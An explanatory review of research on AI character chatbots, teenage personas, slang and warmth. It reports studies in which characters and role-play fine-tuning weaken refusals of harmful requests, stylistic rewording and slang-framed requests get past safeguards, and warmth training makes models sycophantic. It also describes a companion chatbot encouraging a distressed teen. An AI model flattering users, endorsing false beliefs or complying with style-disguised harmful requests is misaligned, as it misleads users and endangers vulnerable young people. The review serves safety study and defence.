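Characters on public platforms answer harmful questions far more often than ordinary chatbots do. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Talkie, using 5,000 of the harder questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety test that covers 16 kinds of harm, from toxic language to fraud.

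On each platform, the team chose the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random. They asked each character 50 questions, each in a new chat, and each group of 100 characters together covered the full set of questions. A separate model judged the answers. The team did not count adult content as unsafe if the platform allowed the character to produce it.

The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms ranged from just under 39% (LoveScape) to 80% (Joyland), while every general-purpose model was below 25%. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, a statistically significant difference on eight, which gives companies a commercial reason not to change them.

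To compare characters across platforms, Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's unsafe rate from the character's own. The table gives some of the averages.

| Character | Unsafe rate compared with its platform (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Child | −9.7 |
| Teenager, young adult or middle-aged | about +0.3 |
| Male | +2.1 |
| No gender | −3.7 |
| Friend of the user | −4.2 |
| Enemy of the user | +8.2 |
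| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −10 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +13 |
| Villain or member of a criminal group | more than +15 |

Teenage characters were about as safe as adult ones. Child characters were safer, but Wei and colleagues point out that they must be barred from adult content, and characters with that restriction tended to be safer on other subjects too. Safety did not differ significantly between male, female and non-binary characters, and a character's race had a negligible effect overall.

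However, "school student" was among the ten occupations with the highest unsafe rates, and "classmate" was among the ten least safe relationships to the user. This may be because many of these characters are bullies or rivals in school dramas, in which case the plot matters more than the character's age. The team also trained software to predict which characters were unusually unsafe, and "young adult" was one of the features that its best overall model relied on most, but this measure doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered a character's predicted risk.

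These are all correlations among characters that users wrote for their own purposes. Cruel and humble characters differ throughout their descriptions, and teenage characters differ from middle-aged ones in much besides age.

The platform seems to matter more than the character. The safest and least safe platforms differed by about 41 points, far more than most differences in the table. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a later test of chatbots with users in crisis, found a similar pattern. On Character.AI, the share of conversations with at least five warning signs of harm was 85.0% for a friend character, 86.7% for a bully and 92.5% for a therapist. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was between 10% and 23%. If personality were the main cause, the friend should have done much better than the bully.

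In the same test, the general-purpose model Grok 4.3 reached that level of harm in 65% to 100% of conversations, depending on the condition, so poor results are not limited to companion apps. The data cannot separate the effects of system prompts, training and product design. Wei and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because the platforms differ from ordinary chatbots in the underlying model as well as in the characters.

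Their test may also miss failures that appear only later in a conversation, because they asked each question in a new chat. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models built to play characters in seven-turn conversations. Of the conversations that became unsafe, only 16.42% did so at the first reply, while 43.56% had their first unsafe reply after the third turn. A teenage character could therefore do no worse than an adult one on single questions and still behave differently later in a conversation.

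### What role-play training does to refusals

Using the same model for different characters separates a character's effect from its platform's. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each on dialogue for a different role, and gave every copy 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.46% of them, and the fine-tuned copies refused 74.78% on average.

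The loss varied widely with the role. The refusal rate was only 23.5% for Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, and 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for a character called Queen Catherine. Zhao and colleagues use Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda* named in the paper's title, to illustrate how a model can adopt a character's playful tone to justify a harmful answer, so a likeable character does not guarantee safety.

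Their remedy, called SaRFT, tries to find the training examples that do the damage. It begins with two scores for each example:

s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In these formulas, x is the user's message and y is the reply in the training data. π_ref is the probability the original model gives that reply. π_role is the probability the same model gives it when a system prompt tells the model to play the character, and π_unsafe is the probability when the prompt also tells it to ignore moral and legal limits. If s_unsafe is higher than s_role, the reply fits a misbehaving model better than it fits the character, and the method marks the example as harmful. It marked 40.38% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 19.67% of Hawking's.

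SaRFT then trains the model on the role but penalises it when its behaviour on the marked examples departs from the original model's. Zhao and colleagues tested this on three models and ten roles. The next table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
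| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT made the models safer than ordinary role-play training did, with about the same role-playing scores, but it did not fully restore the original safety of any of the three. Results for known jailbreaks were more mixed. Ordinary role-play training made Llama much less resistant to them but made Qwen and Gemma slightly more resistant, perhaps because those two had become worse at decoding disguised requests.

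The role-play study is much better evidence that a character can weaken refusals than a survey of platforms is, because every copy started from the same model. It does not settle whether age has an effect. The ten roles include a five-year-old boy, but Zhao and colleagues sorted the characters as good or bad and did not compare young with old. The prompt that puts the model in character also tells it not to be too formal or polite, so character and level of formality change together. The models were small, with at most nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training.

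A character's goodness doesn't guarantee safe replies either. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers held simulated conversations on Character.AI and rated 35.7% of the replies harmful. Harm was most frequent when the chatbot supported and mirrored a user in a high-risk state, so a character can do harm by being warm and agreeable.

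### When the user writes in slang

Slang in a user's message could weaken safeguards in two ways. A model might detect that a request is harmful but comply because of the slang, or it might fail to detect the harm.

The best evidence on style comes from Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven safety tests and cut each one down to its subject, removing words such as "create a list of". They gave both versions to 36 models, and 32 produced harmful answers more often for the full requests. The increase tended to be larger in models that gave more attention to the stylistic words than to the subject (a rank correlation of 0.456). It was largest in Mistral's models, while Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families showed little increase or even a decrease.

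One weakness of this comparison is that removing "create a list of" takes away most of the request along with the style, so a model may respond to the remaining phrase with a definition or a question. A further experiment with artificial styles gave the same result, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But most of the styles are formats, so they differ from a teenager's use of "ngl" and lowercase letters, which doesn't ask for a different kind of document.

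Panda and Rai (2025) tested 16 models in *Say It Differently* and found that rewording harmful requests in tones such as fear or curiosity usually made the models more likely to comply. Slang was not among the 11 styles they tested.

There is more direct evidence that models misunderstand slang. *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 with young people, parents and professional moderators on the language of Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024. This language borrows heavily from games and memes. According to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, participants and models had to understand a phrase, recognise the context of a comment, and judge whether it posed a safety risk.

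"Let him cook" usually means that someone is doing well and should be left to continue, but people also say it to mock someone about to embarrass himself. A model could define the phrase correctly and still miss bullying that depends on context. 404 Media reports that this kind of language may get past automated moderation, and that parents struggle with it too. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones can probably define the phrases it used. But slang changes quickly, and a model learns a new expression only after people have used it in writing for a while.

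Slang can also hide the purpose of a request from a recent model. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, gave seven frontier models prompts on subjects such as grooming and emotional dependence. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. One failure involved a grooming request presented as a translation into or out of teenage slang. A single example cannot show that the slang caused the failure, since the same request might have worked as well if presented as a French exercise.

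For a company with a youthful chatbot, the main risk may be indirect. People tend to adapt their language to the person they are talking to. If they do the same with chatbots, one that uses slang will receive more of it, and any software that checks the messages will have to interpret that slang. The chatbot's safeguards could then work less well even if the model itself was no easier to persuade. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

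### When the chatbot replies in slang

Slang doesn't have to change the substance of a reply, so an instruction to use slang would weaken a model's safeguards only if it also changed what the model refuses to do.

Slang and a young character might weaken a model's safeguards because safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse in the voice of its default persona. An instruction to speak differently could therefore make a refusal less likely as well as change its wording. The findings on persona drift are consistent with this, because flippant and irreverent traits lie far from the default persona and requests for a particular voice can move a model away from it. However, capable models can follow many style instructions without changing the rest of their behaviour, and a list of slang terms contains nothing that favours harmful answers.

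None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of slang in a model's replies. A researcher could have tested this by sending ChatGPT the same harmful requests with OpenAI's "Gen Z" trait on and off and comparing the answers.

Even this simple test would need careful grading. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a reply was a refusal, and many other studies also rely on a model to grade answers. If the grading model recognises formal refusals better than slangy ones, the results will show a loss of safety that never occurred. The grading model could also miss harmful advice in unfamiliar wording.

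### When a company trains a model on casual language

Fine-tuning on a particular style can weaken a model's safeguards even when all the training examples are harmless. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of 1,000 ordinary instructions, including one where every instruction asked for a list and another where every instruction asked for a poem. All the fine-tuned models became more likely to answer harmful requests, and the likelihood increased most when the request had the same style as the training examples.

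Xiao and colleagues think the model learns to associate the style with harmless requests, so a model that has seen a thousand innocent requests for poems treats the next one as innocent too. Two further results support this explanation. Training on a mixture of styles did the least damage, and adding more examples without any style greatly reduced the effect.

If slang works the same way, fine-tuning a chatbot on friendly teenage chat would make it most vulnerable to harmful requests in teenage slang, which is also the style its users are most likely to write in. This is a prediction based on other styles, since Xiao and colleagues did not test slang.

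Their results for six styles don't support the idea that informality is especially dangerous. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each of lists, poems, news stories, legal documents, Shakespearean English and computer code. Fine-tuning on legal documents, the most formal of these, did the most damage in all three models. It raised the rate of harmful answers to requests in that style by 70.5 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 3B, 56.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 43.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

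Shakespearean English is perhaps the closest of the six to slang, since it changes how the model talks as well as the form of the document. It raised the rate by 13.2 points in Llama and 16.0 in Gemma, and lowered it by 6.0 in Qwen. Some of the models already answered many harmful requests in Shakespearean English before the fine-tuning, which may partly explain the smaller changes.

The proposed solution, SafeStyle, requires only 50 extra training examples. The developer takes harmful requests with safe answers, rewrites the requests in the style of the training data, and adds them to the 10,000 ordinary examples. In every combination of model and style that Xiao and colleagues tested, the rate of harmful answers was lower than before the fine-tuning. For legal documents in Qwen, the rate fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 70.5. Safety examples in the matching style also worked better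 than the same examples in their original wording.

A company that wants a slangy chatbot could do the same with 50 harmful requests in slang. It would need to update the requests as the slang changed, and probably ask some teenagers whether the requests sounded right.

### The experiment that would separate age from slang

None of the studies described here changes only a character's age or only its register. Wei and colleagues come closest to isolating age, but their characters differ in many other ways. The closest study on register, by Xiao and colleagues, tested styles other than slang. Researchers could separate the two effects in a controlled experiment using existing tools.

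An experiment to answer this would start with one model and four system prompts, one for each combination of age (16 or 40) and speech (slang or standard English). Everything else about the character would stay the same, including name, hobbies, temper and relationship to the user. The character should have no job, because a 40-year-old lawyer and a 16-year-old schoolgirl differ in more than age. Each prompt should have several wordings, in case one odd phrase produces the result.

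If U is the share of conversations that contain an unsafe reply, the effect of age is the average difference between the two ages:

age effect = ½ [(U₁₆,slang − U₄₀,slang) + (U₁₆,standard − U₄₀,standard)]

The effect of slang is likewise the difference between slang and standard English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 16-year-old character is unsafe in 14% of conversations in slang and 10% in standard English, and the 40-year-old in 13% and 9%. Age then adds one percentage point and slang adds four. If the 40-year-old were instead unsafe in 9% of conversations in both registers, slang would be a problem only in combination with the teenage character. A study that changed age and register together could not detect this.

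The model may treat a 40-year-old who talks like a teenager as a comic character, and comedians are far from the assistant on some of Lu and colleagues' maps. The experiment should therefore also test the model without a character, once in slang and once in standard English. Comparing the two would show the effect of slang when there is no age for it to clash with.

Simulated users would send every version the same requests, half in slang and half in standard English. Some requests should be harmful, and others should only look harmful, such as a question about a drug for a biology lesson. Without the second kind, a chatbot that refused everything would appear perfectly safe. A third group should come from simulated teenagers with ordinary troubles, since bad advice about a secret or a quarrel is a more common danger for them than a request for something illegal. The conversations should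 last at least seven turns because many failures in *CompanionSafe* appeared late.

The graders should not know which version they are reading. One way to hide this is to translate every transcript into standard English and remove any mention of the character's age. Translation can lose a threat or a joke, so young people who know the slang should compare a sample of the translations with the originals.

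Detecting a small effect would take many conversations. A simple comparison needs about 3,800 conversations in each group to detect an increase from 10% to 12%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. If the test covers two ages, two chatbot registers and two user registers, that is roughly 960 conversations for each of the eight combinations. Using the same requests in every combination would probably reduce the number, but even the full test would be small for a company that runs millions of conversations.

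A second stage would test fine-tuning. Researchers would take a set of harmless replies, rewrite them in slang without changing the advice, and train one copy of the model on each version. A third copy would be trained on the slang version plus 50 safety examples in slang. If only the copy trained on slang without the safety examples became less safe, the casual style would be the cause and SafeStyle would work as a remedy. On an openly available model, researchers could also record each copy's position on the Assistant Axis to see whether slang makes the model less safe by moving it away from its default persona.

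## Does eagerness to please make a chatbot easier to steer?

Training a language model to sound warm can make it more likely to accept a false statement from its user, though researchers disagree about how much of this effect comes from the warmth and how much from the extra training. But in the largest experiment on the subject, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

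### How training on approval leads to agreement

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a chatbot which replies people prefer. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

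Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this procedure can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the most common version, the scores must predict people's choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here y and y′ are two replies and r is the score. If people choose a reply that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects the mistake 73% of the time, the agreeing reply ends up with a score one point higher. Training then changes how likely the model is to give each reply:

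new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

The number β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeing replies always score one point more than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score higher, the same training makes the model more truthful. A model that never agreed with the mistake before training still never agrees afterwards, because training multiplies the existing odds, which are zero.

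People may prefer agreement because it feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as users do when they click a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Although corrections usually scored higher, a chatbot trained with these reward models would learn to agree with users' wrong guesses on many questions.

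A supportive or fun persona may add to the problem in two ways. Supportive people in training text often avoid contradicting others, so a model that imitates them may do the same. And if a company asks raters which reply sounds more like a fun friend, the raters may mark down replies that spoil the mood by correcting the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

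The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This explanation fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report a test that removed one change at a time.

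Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it relied on the users' response and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

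OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI intended the update to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive, and youth had nothing to do with it. But a company that chooses a young character's tone by asking trial users what they like would rely on the same kind of evidence that misled OpenAI.

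### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* and updates their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The team started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. The team told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, validation of feelings, contractions and a relaxed, informal style, and to keep the facts unchanged. The team then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the models had become warmer.

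Each model answered 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

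The team also added sentences to the questions, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a remark that the user was feeling down. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
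|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (happiness, anger or sadness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models had an error rate about seven points higher even when the user expressed no belief. So only about four of the 11 points in the false-belief row come from agreeing with the user's false belief, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy.

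The paper's summary reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, which is closer to the worst results than to the typical one. In the preprint's tables, GPT-4o never lost more than about eight points of accuracy, averaged across the tasks. Qwen lost 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief.

Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after controlling for length.

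Putting the friendly instructions in the system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the preprint, Qwen's accuracy fell by about nine points when the user stated a false belief, but Llama 70B's rose by four points on unmodified questions. This setup is closer to Duolingo's Lily, whose character comes from a prompt.

The experiment always combined warmth with casual language, so the extra errors could come from the warmth, the casual language or both. This is its main limitation as evidence about youthful chatbots.

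### Was the training to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the decline in reliability. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and, as a control, trained models on the original replies without changing the tone. These models also got worse. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the misconceptions test fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original or the warm replies. Its mathematics score fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones.

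Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the short questions used for testing. If they are right, training a companion app's model on chat logs could make the model less accurate, whatever personality the app gives it.

Their results don't refute the Oxford experiment, because the two differ in scale and in how they tested the models. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, which extra training may damage more easily. In the Oxford experiment, only the smallest model's score fell on a separate standard test of general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for written answers, which give a model more room to soften a correction.

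The cold models are still good evidence that warmth has some effect of its own, since they learned from the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. But they are an imperfect control, because GPT-4o had rewritten the replies they learned from, whereas Shi and colleagues used the replies that users had originally received. An experiment that tested original, cold and warm replies in the same way would settle more of the disagreement.

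The effect of sadness is also uncertain. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to the questions, their models became slightly less sycophantic and did better on a test of honesty.

### Do agreeable characters agree more?

Agreeable characters are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones in most of the small models researchers have tested. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 openly available models play them. For each character, each model rated 40 statements from a personality questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then replied to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement.

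More agreeable characters gave in more often in nine of the 13 models. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. In the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters gave in less often (a correlation of −0.48).

Giving a model a character usually made it less sycophantic than it was as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the user 36% of the time as an assistant but only 5% on average in character. Gemma 3 1B was the main exception, rising from 37% to 59%. Some of the drop in the other models may come from the scoring, because software sorted the replies by keywords and could miss agreement in a character's unusual wording. The messages also asked about opinions, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake.

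Shah and colleagues compared characters by agreeableness, not age. A teenage character could score high or low. For example, Duolingo's Lily is sarcastic and hard to impress, so she may flatter learners less than a cheerful adult tutor would.

### Does accepting a false belief lead to prohibited content?

Steering a chatbot into saying the Earth is flat doesn't show that it will also produce something its safety training forbids. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and found that the warm and original models refused at similar rates. Shi and colleagues used a different safety test, on which the share of safe replies fell by only two to four percentage points after warm training. Training on the original replies changed that share by similar amounts, raising it in one model and lowering it in two.

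These results suggest that warmth doesn't weaken all of a model's safeguards. They are less informative about patient manipulators, because the tests don't include a user who first befriends the chatbot or gives it a false reason for the request. A warm model might be vulnerable to such a user, since it is more likely to believe the false reason. Researchers could test this by giving warm and cold models the same borderline requests over several turns, with and without a false claim about the user.

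Warmth training changed how often some models declined ordinary questions. According to the preprint, Llama 70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts before the training and 50 afterwards, while Mistral Small went from 60 to 91. Most of these prompts were ordinary exam questions, so fewer refusals could be an improvement. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have missed refusals in friendlier words.

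A user's mood can affect safety even in a model without warmth training. Shi and colleagues found that adding a happy remark to harmful requests lowered the unmodified Llama's rate of safe replies by 6.5 percentage points.

A chatbot's agreement can endanger teenagers even when nobody asks for prohibited content. Sanford (2025), in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, describes a test in which a researcher posing as a teenage girl told a companion chatbot that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The companion said it sounded like an adventure and talked of going with her, when the girl needed someone to ask about the voices. A filter for harmful requests would probably let this pass, because a trip to the woods is not a forbidden subject.

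Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped with the tests, told Sanford that companions tend to give users the answers they prefer because companies profit when users come back. She calls these relationships "frictionless". This tendency to please is a plausible explanation of the reply about the woods, although the model may simply have failed to connect the two remarks.

### Can a company keep the warmth and remove the agreement?

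Good therapists and teachers can be kind without agreeing, and a model can probably learn to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues write only that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default". They suggest rewarding both during training, or using examples of honest disagreement from skilled therapists.

Developers can use persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, to measure and reduce sycophancy inside a model. The sycophancy vector is calculated like the Assistant Axis, but it is the difference between the model's average activations under system prompts that call for sycophancy and under prompts that call for the opposite. The further the activations lie in this direction, the more sycophantic the reply is likely to be, so a developer can watch for drift toward sycophancy during a conversation. Subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations makes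 the model less sycophantic, but too large a multiple may make it needlessly contrary or incoherent.

Vectors made for another purpose can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this with vectors for ordinary critical roles, such as *sceptic* and *judge*. In Gemma, selected roles had 68% of the effect of a vector made specifically for sycophancy, and in Qwen they had 98%. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors in a very small check of 16 facts, but their effect on the models' general abilities is unknown.

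*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) provides more direct evidence that parts of sycophancy are separable. It reports different directions inside models for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. Its experiments could change each behaviour without disturbing the others. A company could therefore make a chatbot less likely to agree with false claims and still have it praise users heavily. Warmth was not one of the three behaviours, so the result suggests only by analogy that warmth can be separated from agreement.

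Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, come closer to testing this. They trained six models to stop playing a sycophantic persona even when a system prompt asks for it. For each question, they paired the sycophantic reply with one from a persona that was "honest and supportive", and moved the model from the first towards the second. The models largely kept the supportive behaviour, but their general abilities declined moderately. Some of the models were from 2026, such as Gemma 4. However, another model graded the replies, and the sycophantic persona was more extreme than everyday sycophancy.

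Tests of sycophancy can confuse it with kindness, which makes the two look harder to separate than they are. *FIGS* (2026) addresses this with 50 pairs of replies that have the same warm opening and reasoning. In each pair, one reply reaches the conclusion that the facts support, and the other sides with the user. The paper also gives examples of warm replies that an older test wrongly marks as sycophantic. In one, the chatbot sympathises with someone who had raised a job candidate's hopes, then tells them they caused real harm and should admit the mistake. The Oxford results mostly avoid this problem because they depend on whether factual answers were right.

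Matching tone to the subject has helped a little. Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples that were direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm in emotional conversations. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted the user's view in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%. Making every reply warm left the figure at 3.7%, though it had little room to fall. Tone alone is a poor remedy, since the model trained to vary its tone still gave in more than 90% of the time.

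Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a user's false belief:

corrected score = r(y) − λ·A(y)

A(y) is 1 if the reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, where agreement scored one point too high, a penalty of 1 would keep the model at its original 20%. The penalty wouldn't lower the score of a sympathetic correction, because it applies only to agreement. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, though, since a reply can endorse a belief by omission. The team derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

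For a youthful chatbot, that detector would have to work on slang. A company could write pairs of replies that use the same slang and show the same sympathy, but one accepts a teenager's mistaken claim and the other corrects it. It could use some of the pairs to train the chatbot to prefer the correction, and the rest to check that the detector does not mistake a friendly "i get it" for agreement.

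## How do teenagers respond to a chatbot that talks like a friend their age?

Young teenagers tend to prefer a friendly chatbot to one that keeps reminding them it is a machine, and they feel closer to the friendly one. But the experiment behind this finding tested warmth, and its friendly chatbot claimed no age and used almost no slang. There is less evidence about harm. Surveys link heavy use of AI to loneliness but cannot establish which comes first, and the most detailed research on how companion chatbots keep people talking was done with adults.

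### How many teenagers use companions?

Robb and Mann (2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media survey from April and May 2025, they asked 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" Of these, 52% did so at least a few times a month, which Robb and Mann count as regular use, and 13% did so daily.

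The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but ChatGPT or Claude could also count if someone used them as companions. This definition made it easy to confuse companions with ordinary chatbots, and Robb told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that some teenagers might have done so.

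Surveys that ask about particular uses give lower numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots, mostly to look things up or do schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, published in November 2026, describes the largest survey, in which Gallup covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

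| Sample | What respondents reported | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever using an AI companion | 72% |
| | Using one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| | Using or seeing one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| US, 13–17, autumn 2025 | Having casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| | Getting emotional support or advice from one | 12% |
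| US, 9–17, spring 2026 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| | Doing so at least once a week | about 11% |
| 16 countries, 15–22, 2026 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

The two American surveys from 2025 agree more closely than their headlines suggest, since both found that 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support. The 2026 figure of 32% includes children who had discussed their feelings with AI only once or twice, and the share who did so weekly is close to 12%. So roughly one American teenager in eight seems to turn to a chatbot for emotional support, and many more have tried it.

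A school survey produced a far higher number. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This category is broad enough to include a pupil who felt overwhelmed by homework and asked a chatbot for help with it. Recruitment may also have affected the results, because Pew and Common Sense Media reached children through their parents, and some children may be reluctant to admit to having an AI friend in a survey a parent gave them.

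Most teenagers prefer people to chatbots. In Robb and Mann's survey, 67% found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with friends, and 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at six or below out of ten, 16% chose a chatbot.

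These figures don't separate teenage characters from other chatbots, so we can learn little from them about youthful personas in particular. One child told Common Sense Media that "ChatGPT is my friend", even though ChatGPT does not claim to be a teenager.

### Testing a friendly chatbot against a machine-like one

Kim and colleagues tested friendliness directly with 284 pairs of American parents and children, recruited through an online research platform. The children were 11 to 15, with an average age of 13. Nine in ten had used ChatGPT, and 58% had used a companion app.

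The team used GPT-4.5 to write two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. The friendly chatbot says it cares about the pupil and is proud of them, and adds, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The machine-like one says that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience. Both encourage the pupil to speak to the group, but the friendly chatbot mostly offers encouragement, while the machine-like one also suggests that the group may have overlooked the ideas by accident and that a calm explanation usually helps.

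Every parent and child read both conversations in random order, then rated each chatbot. The paper reports only the children's ratings, which ran from 1 to 5.

| Children's rating | Friendly | Machine-like | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

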